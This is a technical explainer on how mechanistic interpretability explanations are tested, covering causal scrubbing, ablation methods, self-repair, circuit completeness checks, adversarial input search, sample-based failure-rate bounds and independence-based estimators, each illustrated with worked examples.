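In resampling ablation, researchers run a network on one input, replace the activations of some parts with the activations those parts produce on another input from the data, and measure how much worse the network does. If an explanation correctly leaves those parts out, the swap should make little difference.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) extends this test to a whole explanation. The method replaces the unexplained parts, and also the explained parts wherever the explanation implies the change is harmless.

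### The algorithm

To use causal scrubbing, researchers first write the explanation as a graph. Each node is a quantity the network supposedly computes, and the edges show which quantities depend on which others. They then match each node to a part of the network. Two inputs are interchangeable for that part if they give its node the same value. For a part with no node, all inputs are interchangeable.

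The algorithm works back from the output:

1. Pick a reference input and note its correct answer.
2. For each explained part that feeds the output, pick a random input that gives its node the same value as the reference input does. For the unexplained parts, pick any input at random.
3. Do the same for the parts that feed each explained part, but match the input picked for that part instead of the reference input.
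4. At the start of the network, run each branch on the input picked for it, and compare the final output with the correct answer for the reference input.

If a part's output goes to two places, the algorithm makes two copies of the part, so that each can have its own input. The number of copies can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

Suppose a network predicts the score in a game with three dice. The game gives 10 points if the first two dice both show 4 or more, and another 5 points if the third die is even. In the network, part A detects whether the first die shows 4 or more, and part B does the same for the second die. Part C combines their results and outputs 10 or 0, and part D adds 5 or 0 for the third die. The network is always right, but the explanation covers only A, B and C.

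Take the roll (5, 6, 2) as the reference input. It pays 15 points. The algorithm might pick these replacements:

| Part | What the new roll must match | Roll picked |
|---|---|---|
| C | Both of the first two dice are high | (4, 5, 1) |
| A | The first die is high, as in C's roll | (6, 2, 2) |
| B | The second die is high, as in C's roll | (1, 4, 6) |
| D | Nothing | (2, 3, 5) |

We use C's roll only to choose the rolls for A and B. A and B each detect a high die, so C gives 10, even though neither of their rolls would earn the 10 points by itself. D gives 0 because its third die is odd, so the scrubbed network predicts 10 instead of 15, a squared error of 25. Half the time, D's roll and the reference roll differ in whether the third die is odd, so the average loss is 12.5.

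The test compares the network's outputs with the correct answers and never calculates the explanation's prediction, E(x). An explanation in which C gives 7 points instead of 10 would get the same result, because it makes the same rolls interchangeable. A good result therefore doesn't bound the remainder, R(x). In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop a related theory in which researchers make matching changes in the network and the explanation and compare the results.

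### The score

Redwood Research reports the result as loss recovered:

score = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − model loss)

If the baseline loss is 5.0, the scrubbed loss is 3.2 and the model's own loss is 3.0, the score is 1.8/2.0, or 90%. The score can be negative or above 100%.

One possible baseline is the loss from shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs. For the dice game this loss is 50, so the explanation that omits the third die scores 37.5/50, or 75%.

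A high score means little unless the explanation is specific. If the explanation is that everything in the network matters, it permits no swaps, so it scores 100%. For the same reason, a circuit can score well while containing parts that do nothing. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* found that removing 20% of the connections from two of the published circuits it examined had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

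### Balanced parentheses

Redwood Research applied the method to a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The network is right 99.99% of the time on random strings. A string is balanced if it passes two tests:

- The count test requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses.
- The order test requires that, reading from the right, the opening parentheses never outnumber the closing ones.

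The researchers had already concluded that two attention heads perform the count test and a third performs the order test. They began with this explanation and then made it more accurate or more detailed:

| Explanation | Scrubbed loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads test the count and one tests the order | 0.52 | 88% |
| The count heads also check that the first parenthesis is open | 0.30 | 93% |
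| The second explanation, plus how the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| The second explanation, plus how the order head checks each position | 0.68 | 84% |
| The second explanation, plus both details | 1.22 | 72% |

The correction in the second row made the explanation more accurate, but a researcher who had seen only the first score of 88% would have had little reason to suspect that the explanation needed correcting.

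The researchers describe the losses as roughly additive because 0.53 and 0.68 add up to nearly 1.22, but both of those losses include the 0.30 that was already there. Measured from 0.30, the two details raise the loss by 0.23 and 0.38 separately, and by 0.92 together. The remaining 0.31, a third of the joint increase, is an interaction between the errors in the two details. This interaction is about three times its standard error, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain it.

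The scores also look better than they are because the baseline is poor. The baseline shuffles the network's answers, which gives a loss of 4.30 because the network is very confident. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, and a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of about 0.57. That program would score 87%, compared with 72% for the most detailed explanation.

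Redwood's researchers later acknowledged that they should have included this comparison. They still consider the explanation meaningful because the scrubbed network is too confident, and they expect rescaling its outputs would make it much better than a constant guess. The scrubbed network's 82% accuracy gives some support to this view, since always answering "unbalanced" would be 74% accurate.

Another check shows that a score may depend little on a particular claim. In one version of the explanation, which scores 88%, a first-layer head supplies information to the count heads. When the researchers replaced that head's output with its output on a random string, the score fell only to 84%.

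### Induction heads

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a two-layer language model without MLPs. An induction head continues repeated text. If B followed A earlier, the head predicts B when A appears again. The model has two such heads, both in its second layer.

An attention head compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and copies values from the best matches. According to the standard explanation, an induction head's queries and values come directly from the tokens, and its keys come from a first-layer head that attends to the previous token. The key at token B therefore contains the information that token A came before it.

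The induction study tested this explanation on web text that ended in tokens for which induction is often useful. The model's loss was 0.160. For the baseline, the researchers ran only the induction heads on unrelated text, which raised the loss to 0.213. They scrubbed the queries, keys and values separately and then together:

| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
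| Standard explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads remain intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads act as if they attend only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The score rose from 76% to 91% partly because the explanation covered less, so the test no longer disturbed four of the heads. The last explanation scores lower, but the researchers preferred it because it describes more of what those heads do.

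For the standard explanation, the separate tests lower the score by 49, 21 and 10 points, a total of 80, but the joint test lowers it by only 65. Adding the separate effects therefore overestimates the damage here, whereas it underestimated the damage in the parentheses network. Scrubbing everything at once includes these interactions in the score, though only on average.

The scores from the two studies aren't comparable because their baselines differ. If the induction study had used a baseline with a loss of 5, its standard explanation would have scored 99% instead of 35%, with the same errors.

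### Zero, mean, resampling and optimal ablation

The value that replaces an activation can matter as much as which parts are replaced. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over the data. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), uses the constant that least harms the network's average performance.

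The dice game shows how the choice changes the result. In the original network, the omitted part D gives 0 or 5. In a second network, for a game that always awards the extra 5 points, D gives −1 or 1 depending on the third die, and the next layer multiplies the absolute value by 5. The third die has no effect on this network's prediction, so an explanation can safely ignore it.

| Replacement for D | Score when D's value matters | Score when only its absolute value matters |
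|---|---|---|
| Zero | 75% | 33% |
| Mean | 87.5% | 33% |
| Another input's value | 75% | 100% |
| Best constant | 87.5% | 100% |

In the second network, D has a mean of zero but never takes that value. Zero and mean ablation therefore break a calculation that works for every value D actually takes. In the first network, mean ablation gives a better score than resampling because predicting 2.5 every time halves the average squared error, even though that prediction is never right.

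Redwood Research prefers resampling to replacing a part's value with zero or an average, partly because those values may never have occurred in training, so the later layers' response to them could be arbitrary. These replacements also remove all variation, which can make an important part look unnecessary. Redwood gives the example of a network trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches parts off during training. The network might learn to use a backup whenever a main part is off. Zeroing the main part then activates the backup and does little harm, but giving the main part a value from another input gives later layers misleading information.

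Li and Janson object that resampling both deprives the network of information, which they call deletion, and misleads it, which they call spoofing. It misleads the network because the replacement activation contains information about another input. They want to keep spoofing as small as possible when measuring how important a part is.

They prove that the best constant never gives a higher average loss than any other replacement chosen without regard to the current input. The average loss under resampling is an average of the losses from many constants, so the best constant can't have a higher loss than that average. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, so the best constant does at least as well as either.

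In practice, optimal ablation increases the loss much less than other ablation methods do. Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLPs in the smallest GPT-2 on sentences where one named person gives something to another and the model must supply the recipient's name. For the median component, the loss increase from optimal ablation was 11% of the increase from zero ablation, 18% of that from resampling and 33% of that from mean ablation.

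They also tested counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a matching sentence with different names. Optimal ablation produced 89% of the increase that this method did. But counterfactual ablation needs a matching input, which is hard to construct for more general behaviours.

Optimal ablation is useful for finding parts that the network can do without. It is less suitable for bounding the effect of the unexplained part, because it picks the fixed value that does the least harm. The proofs for the largest-number task used the worst permitted values instead. Resampling, which uses values from other inputs, lies between the two. When a misleading value from another input changes the answer, it shows that the omitted part can affect the answer, so the change isn't just measurement error.

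Researchers must also decide whether to take the values of several unexplained parts from the same input or from separate ones. Values from the same input do occur together. Using separate inputs tests new combinations, but some of them may never occur. Redwood Research uses one input for all the unexplained parts that feed the same explained part, and separate inputs otherwise.

More recent studies still differ in approach. Hadad and colleagues used both zeros and values from nearby images for their circuits. Ameisen and colleagues kept the unexplained error at its original value, which doesn't test whether the error matters.

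### Rare failures

Because the score is an average, a few severe failures can have little effect on it. In the earlier example, the baseline loss is 5.0 and the model loss is 3.0. If scrubbing raises the loss by 10 on 1% of inputs and leaves the rest unchanged, the average rises by 0.1 and the score is 95%. An increase of 0.1 on every input would give the same score. For a language model, an increase of 0.1 makes the correct token about 10% less likely, while an increase of 10 makes it about 22,000 times less likely.

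Even rarer failures may not appear in the test at all. Redwood Research ran each parentheses experiment on 2,000 scrubbed inputs. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 draws would be absent from a sample of that size 82% of the time.

If 2,000 independent draws produce no failures, researchers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.15%. This limit applies only to inputs and swaps drawn in the same way. It doesn't bound the loss from a failure or the average loss, since a rare failure can have an arbitrarily large loss.

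Some swaps are impossible because the data contain no suitable input. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at three positions and a particular surname at three others. There is probably no second text like it, so the test can't replace it with an equivalent one. The test also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, even if one occurs without the other elsewhere.

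### Errors that cancel

An average can also hide frequent errors if scrubbing improves the network's performance on some inputs and worsens it on others. Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, looked for such cases in small artificial networks whose workings they knew. They first checked that the method could distinguish better explanations from worse ones by testing all 24 possible orders as explanations of a network that adds four digits in a fixed order. The scrubbed loss rose as the proposed order got more steps wrong.

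They then constructed a false explanation that passes. The task is to add several numbers, the last of which is always −1 or 1. The network adds them correctly but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. According to the explanation, the last number doesn't matter. Scrubbing replaces it with the last number from a random input:

| Last number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error after scrubbing |
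|---|---|---|---|
| Either | The same | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the explanation scores 100%, although the replacement changes the output in half of all cases. If the loss were squared error instead, the average would rise from 4 to 6, and the explanation would no longer score 100%.

Scheurer and colleagues note that cancellation is more likely when the network performs poorly. If a network's loss is zero on every input, scrubbing can't lower it on any input, so nothing can offset the increases. Language models always have some loss because nobody can predict text perfectly, so errors can cancel.

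Redwood Research had already described how this could happen in real networks. A network may use a rule of thumb and other parts that suppress the rule when it doesn't apply. On data where the rule always works, the suppressing parts only hurt performance. An explanation that omits them therefore performs better, which can hide the loss from other omissions.

Breaking a correlation can have a similar effect. Suppose two parts each add noise of −1 or 1 to the output, always with the same sign. The total is −2 or 2, with an average square of 4. If the test draws the two parts from different inputs, their noise sometimes cancels, and the average square falls to 2. The scrubbed network then does better for a reason unrelated to the explanation.

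The parentheses study probably contains a case of this kind. Splitting the order head's input into separately sampled terms made the explanation more specific, which should make the test harder to pass, but the score rose from 77% to 84%. The researchers concluded that the improvement wasn't legitimate, because mixing terms from different strings had diluted a signal that made the network answer "unbalanced".

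### Proposed repairs

Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs as well as the average, and report that researchers at Redwood had begun to do so. In their example, the size of the change in error averages 1, so this check would expose the false explanation. The check can still miss errors that cancel within a single input.

Researchers could also compare the outputs of the scrubbed and original networks directly. Redwood Research decided against this because an explanation would then have to account for random noise in the network, even if the noise had no effect on average performance. That choice is reasonable for explaining average performance. But to rule out a particular harmful output, researchers need to know how much individual outputs can change, whatever the cause.

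Redwood proposes adding an adversary that searches the details omitted from the explanation for those that would change the scrubbed result the most. For the parentheses network, the adversary could require the order head's terms to come from the same string, which would bring the score back down to 77%.

A stricter version would let the adversary choose the most harmful permitted swap. In the addition example, the adversary would always replace the last number with 1. The error would then be 2 or 4, averaging 3. A network that gives random answers has an error of 6, so the score would fall from 100% to 75%. This comes closer to a worst-case test, but the adversary can use only values found in the data, and it may miss the worst of them.

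A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, wrote that he had been wrong to think he understood "loss explained", and that he didn't know whether explanations with such low scores were mostly right or nearly useless. He later still called it by far the most reasonable metric available. He also wrote that the results had led the group to abandon interpretability research, because he no longer expected faithful explanations of networks beyond toy models. In reply, another researcher reported that explanations of modular addition had held up well under the same kind of test.

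Shlegeris questioned the scores and suggested using them to find candidate explanations, then judging those explanations by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

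## Searching for inputs and combinations on which an explanation fails

Random swaps usually miss a failure that requires a particular input or combination of components. Researchers can instead search for the inputs on which an explanation does worst, or for sets of components whose removal shows that the explanation left something out. Finding a failure refutes the claim that the explanation holds throughout the range searched. Finding none doesn't prove the claim, because a longer or better search might still find one.

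### When either of two components is enough

Suppose components A and B each output 1 whenever the input calls for some behaviour, and the next layer computes

min(1, A + B)

With components A and B both in place, the result is 1. It stays at 1 if a researcher removes only A or only B, and drops to 0 if the researcher removes both. Single-component tests therefore give each component an effect of 0, although their joint effect is 1.

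Suppose a network has two components, A and B, and either one alone can produce a harmful behaviour. An explanation that mentions only A matches the network perfectly on the tested inputs, but disabling A would not stop the behaviour, because B would still produce it. Disabling components in pairs would reveal B, unless a third component could also produce the behaviour, in which case disabling any pair would have no effect.

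In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a real case in the smallest GPT-2. In the task they studied, which Li and Janson later used, the model must supply the recipient's name. Attention heads called Name Movers copy this name to the output. When the researchers removed all the Name Movers at once, the right name's logit lead over the other name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues identified eight of these backup heads and guessed that dropout during training had produced them.

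### Self-repair in language models

Backup heads are an example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for a removed one by changing their output. Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a component's direct and total effects on a token's logit. The direct effect is what the component itself adds to the logit through the residual stream. The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers ablate the component and let all later layers respond.

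In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the total and direct effects of every layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation could also disrupt later layers. When they ablated attention in the middle layers, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. One later attention layer typically contributed more than before, and later MLPs, which normally push down the logit of the most likely token, pushed it down less. The model had never been trained with dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause of this compensation.

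In that study the compensation was fairly regular. At layer 23 of 32, a linear function of the direct effect accounted for 92% of its variation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found much less regularity when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the layers after the ablated head overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

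Part of the repair comes from layer normalization, which has no backup component in it. Let S be the number by which the final normalization divides the residual stream, and S′ its value after the ablation. If nothing else responds, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect)

Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so S′ is smaller than S and everything left in the stream counts for more. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure rough. Small groups of neurons in the last MLP account for much of the remaining compensation, and these neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

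A small effect from ablating a component is therefore ambiguous. The component may be irrelevant, another component may be able to replace it, or the normalization may have hidden the loss. Rushing and Nanda also warn that ablations can produce activations that no input would, so some self-repair may be a side effect of the test. They are not very worried that self-repair will hinder the search for circuits, because a few components matter far more than the others and would still stand out after a partial repair. This argument isn't enough for a bound, which also has to cover cases where the repair is complete.

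### The completeness test

Wang and colleagues designed a test for missing backups. Let C be the circuit, M the whole model, and F the average lead of the right name's logit over the other name's. They remove the same set of heads K from both and compare

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A circuit is complete if this gap is small for every K inside the circuit. In the example with A and B, a circuit that contains only A fails when K is A, because the circuit's output drops to 0 while the model's stays at 1.

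With nothing removed, the gap for their circuit was 0.46, or 13% of the model's lead of 3.56. They couldn't try every K, so they searched in three ways:

- Ten sets of heads chosen at random gave only small gaps.
- Removing a whole class of heads, such as all the Name Movers, also gave only small gaps.
- A greedy search, which built up K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's lead.

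The first two searches suggested that the circuit was complete, but the third showed that it was not. The greedy search usually found sets that mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning, so a researcher would have been unlikely to think of them.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads. With nothing removed, its gap was only 0.1, smaller than the fuller circuit's. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. The greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits, so it showed that neither was complete but, unlike the weaker tests, did not show that the fuller circuit was better.

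### Adversarial ablation of weight components

Some recent explanations divide up a network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) writes the weights as a sum of components. Each component is meant to carry out one mechanism, and the network should need only a few of them for any given input. If the division is right, removing any combination of the unneeded components, wholly or partly, shouldn't change the output.

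The partial and uneven removals help detect components that cancel each other out. Suppose a decomposition contains two meaningless components, with weights 5 and −5, and counts both as unneeded. Removing both equally doesn't change the output, so only a test that removes more of one than of the other would expose them.

These methods also favour explanations with few active components, so they may leave out backups. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) checks for this with a comparison much like the completeness test. It ablates a component both in the full model and in a circuit of only the active components. If the ablation does more damage in the circuit, something outside the circuit was probably compensating in the full model. The comparison is informative only when the ablation does measurable damage in the circuit without making the model fail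 completely. The paper tested two decompositions on a language model's handling of code. The one for the Python libraries numpy and pandas seemed to capture all the relevant computation, but the one for CSS, a language for styling web pages, showed preliminary signs of missing backups.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses an optimizer to search for harmful combinations of masks, the numbers that set how much of each component remains. The optimizer adjusts the masks to push the output as far as it can from the original model's. After about 20 steps, the decomposition was still somewhat robust, and the text it generated wasn't entirely nonsensical. After 160 steps, it was not at all robust. Stopping at 20 steps would have missed the harmful masks found later and made the result look fairly reassuring.

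The paper adds that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable. One possible reason is that an adversary can combine many tiny effects. Suppose that 5,000 unneeded components each raise a logit by 0.01 and another 5,000 lower it by 0.01. Removing them all changes nothing, and removing a random half typically changes the logit by about 0.5. An adversary who removes only the components that raise the logit lowers it by 50. If no input ever affects one group without the other, this failure reveals little about how the network behaves in use, but a bound that covers every mask would still have to allow for it.

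### Searching over inputs

The other approach keeps the ablation method fixed and searches for inputs on which the explanation fails. Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, did this for three published circuits. Two are in the smallest GPT-2. One of these is the circuit for the recipient's name, and the other is the greater-than circuit, which completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a later year. The third, the docstring circuit, is in a four-layer model without MLPs and predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function.

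For each circuit, they replaced everything outside it with activations from a second prompt and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's. They did this for a million pairs of prompts, first pairing any two prompts from the task and then using matched pairs, as the circuits' discoverers had. In a matched pair for the recipient task, for example, the prompts have the same place and object and differ only in the names.

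| Circuit | Matched pairs: average | Matched pairs: worst | Any pairs: average | Any pairs: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |
| Recipient's name | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |

If the model is almost certain of a token, a divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives that token a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 means about 0.015%. In one of the worst matched pairs, Jacob gives Stephen a necklace. The model correctly predicts "Stephen", while the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob".

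For the greater-than circuit, the choice of replacements matters more than the search. Its average result over unrestricted pairs is more than three times its worst result over matched pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the wider choice by arguing that the explanation of the recipient circuit doesn't involve the place or the object, so changing them should do no harm. The wider choice is therefore a fair test of the explanation, though a harder one than the circuits' discoverers set.

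The worst cases also hint at what is missing. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs took their replacements from the same prompt, which has a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even when completing a prompt without that parameter, so components outside the circuit evidently carry information that affects the answer. The recipient circuit did especially badly when the object was a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that other parts of the model become active in romantic contexts, but they haven't traced the mechanism, and the worst pair involves a basketball, which doesn't obviously fit that explanation.

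An explanation can also guide the search for inputs on which the model itself fails, the kind of use Shlegeris proposed. According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds the recipient partly by noticing which name occurs twice. They therefore added a sentence that repeats the recipient's name, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts. When the added sentence repeated the giver's name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They concede that one could have found such simple examples without the circuit. Their analysis also doesn't cover some of the ways heads behaved on these prompts.

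### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a test on n independent samples finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 10,000 clean samples, the failure rate is below 0.03%. A system that handles ten million requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day at that rate. To lower the limit to one in a billion, researchers would need three billion clean samples.

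The samples must be independent. The million pairs in the circuit evaluation came from combining 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso cautiously count them as 1,000 samples. If none of the pairs had failed, the limit on the failure rate would be 0.3% instead of 0.0003%. The samples must also be new, so researchers who repair an explanation after seeing it fail can't count the same samples as evidence for the repaired version.

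Like the earlier limit for 2,000 draws, this one covers only how often failures happen, and only for samples drawn in the same way. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a similar result for the size of the divergence. With 59 independent samples, the largest divergence seen has a 95% chance of being at or above the true 95th percentile. Divergences above that percentile can be arbitrarily large. Among matched pairs for the recipient circuit, only one in 10,000 had a divergence above 5.34, but the largest was 8.83. A test with 1,000 independent pairs would have had a 90% chance of missing all such pairs.

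The recipient prompts mention only eight objects, so testing more of them wouldn't show how the circuit handles a ninth. People who try to make a model misbehave choose their prompts deliberately rather than sampling them from the researchers' test set. A guarantee for every input in a region requires a proof, such as those that verifiers produce for small image networks.

### Bounding the effect of missed components

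A similar calculation can bound the effect of components that a search has overlooked. Testing every component separately often takes too much compute. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations, and each test requires a run of the model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. This takes two forward runs and one backward run.

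The estimate can miss important components. When an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, the slope is nearly zero, so the estimate is small even if a large change would shift the attention. A component's direct effect and its effect through later layers may also nearly cancel, and then a small error in either can make the estimate far too low. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reduces the first problem by recalculating the attention weights exactly, and the second by repeating the estimate with the slopes through one layer at a time set to zero.

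To find out what a method for ranking components misses, researchers can set aside the components it ranks highest and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with that of the subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on the effect of any missed component, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%.

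This bounds part of what an explanation leaves out, but only the effects that components have one at a time. The estimates are unbiased only if components don't interact. In the example of A and B, suppose that each random subset contains any given component with a probability of 10%. Patching A matters only when the subset also contains B, so A's estimated effect is 0.1, while its effect alone is 0 and the joint effect is 1. With three interchangeable components, the estimate falls to 0.01. The joint effect can therefore be large even when the limit on every single effect is low. The limit also applies to the average over the chosen prompts, and the test assumes that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed.

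### Statistical tests of whole circuits

Shi and colleagues apply three strict tests to six circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the model outperform each other about equally often. The independence test checks whether the model's scores with the circuit removed are unrelated to its original scores. The minimality test checks whether every connection in the circuit matters more than connections added at random.

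| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built by hand | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Recipient's name | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The failures are stronger evidence than the passes, because the equivalence and independence tests treat a circuit as good unless the data contradict this. With too little data, even a poor circuit would pass, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

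The four discovered circuits are still far from arbitrary. The circuits for greater-than and the recipient's name matched the model better than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model.

But damage can be a misleading measure when components interact. On the same two tasks, replacing all of the model's activations with those from a similar prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activations. Replacing everything gives the model's normal answer to the other prompt, whereas replacing only part mixes activations from two prompts in a combination the model may never have processed before. The effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues replaced the activations with zeros instead.

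The greater-than circuit fails all three tests, although it had the smallest worst-case divergence in the search over inputs. These results are compatible because the equivalence test depends on how often the circuit does worse than the model, not on how much worse it does. A circuit that is always worse by a tiny amount fails, while one that is worse by 10 on half of the inputs and better by 0.01 on the other half passes.

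## Estimates that assume independence instead of the worst case

The adversary that searched over weight components did its damage by picking out tiny effects with the same sign. A worst-case proof has to allow for the same thing. Ten thousand errors of size 0.01 add up to 100 if they all have the same sign. If their signs are like independent coin flips, the sum is typically about 1, because its size grows only with the square root of the number of errors:

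0.01 × √10,000 = 1

A sum larger than 5 would come up less than once in a million tries. But to prove a limit anywhere near 1 for a particular network, researchers have to show that the errors don't align on any permitted input, and there may be no short proof of this. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the leftover parts of their attention matrices. The alternative is to assume that errors don't align unless there is a reason to think they do, and accept an estimate instead of a bound.

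Even weak correlations between errors can make this estimate far too small. If every pair of the 10,000 errors has a correlation of just 0.01, the typical sum is about 10 instead of 1. Detecting such a weak correlation in any one pair would take tens of thousands of samples, although measuring the whole sum would reveal the problem quickly.

### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a simple default. If we know nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, we estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages:

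E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

If someone later points out a relation between X and Y, we revise the estimate.

The main example is pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so treating the two numbers as independent predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs. One correction is that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles the chance that x + 2 is prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. Mathematicians believe the corrected estimate, but nobody has even proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

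The same reasoning fails for primes that differ by 1. It again predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs, and infinitely many with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probabilities in these arguments account for chance but not for the possibility that the argument has overlooked a relation.

They want to turn this kind of reasoning into a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and always returns a best guess. Its estimates should be consistent with any proofs among the arguments, so if one proves that X is at least 0, the estimate of X should be at least 0 too. It should also ignore irrelevant arguments, and its estimates for two quantities should add up to its estimate for their sum. They list six such properties and know of no estimator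 that has them all.

They also don't expect every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose one overlooked correlation raises a quantity by 10 and another lowers it by 10. An estimate that ignores both is correct because the effects cancel, and adjusting for only the first makes it wrong. Someone who chooses which arguments to submit could push the estimate in the direction they want without saying anything false.

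### One layer, with numbers

For a neural network, the simplest estimators carry the means and covariances of the activations from layer to layer. Suppose 100 neurons apply ReLU to their inputs, and a later neuron adds up the results. The input to neuron i is

zᵢ = 0.316g + 0.949eᵢ

where g is a feature that all 100 neurons read and eᵢ affects only neuron i. All of these are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Each zᵢ then has variance 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, and any two of them have a covariance of 0.1. The estimator works out the total as follows:

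1. The mean of each ReLU output is 1/√(2π), or 0.399, so the total has a mean of 39.9.
2. The variance of each output is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or 0.341. Together the 100 neurons contribute 34.1 to the variance of the total.
3. If two inputs have covariance c, their outputs have a covariance of about c/4 + c²/(4π), which is 0.0258 here. Each of the 4,950 pairs counts twice, which adds 255.

An estimator that assumes the neurons are independent skips the third step and gets a standard deviation of 5.8 instead of 17.0. Suppose the network does something harmful whenever the total exceeds 60. If we treat the total as normally distributed, the chance of harm is 0.03% with a standard deviation of 5.8 and 12% with 17.0. The shared feature accounts for only a tenth of each neuron's variance, but ignoring it makes the estimated chance of harm about 400 times too low.

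The normal approximation can be too low even when the covariances are correct. If there were no shared feature and the neurons were independent, the true chance would be about 0.07%, more than twice the 0.03% from the approximation. ReLU outputs can't fall below 0 but have no upper limit, so their sum exceeds its mean by a large amount more often than a normal variable would.

### Tests on random networks

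Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs without running it. They correct for departures from a normal distribution by tracking the activations' higher cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all 0 for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations depart from one.

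For a network of width n, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error that shrinks like 1/nᴷ. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that the best version of their method needs about n times less computation than sampling when depth is fixed and the required error is small enough. The proof covers networks with random weights and polynomial activation functions, though the experiments mainly use ReLU.

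Covariances between different neurons are small in a wide random network, so a rough formula for them causes little error. But a neuron's own variance isn't small, and applying the same formula to it leaves an error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. When the researchers removed their corrections for this error, the advantage over sampling disappeared in wide networks.

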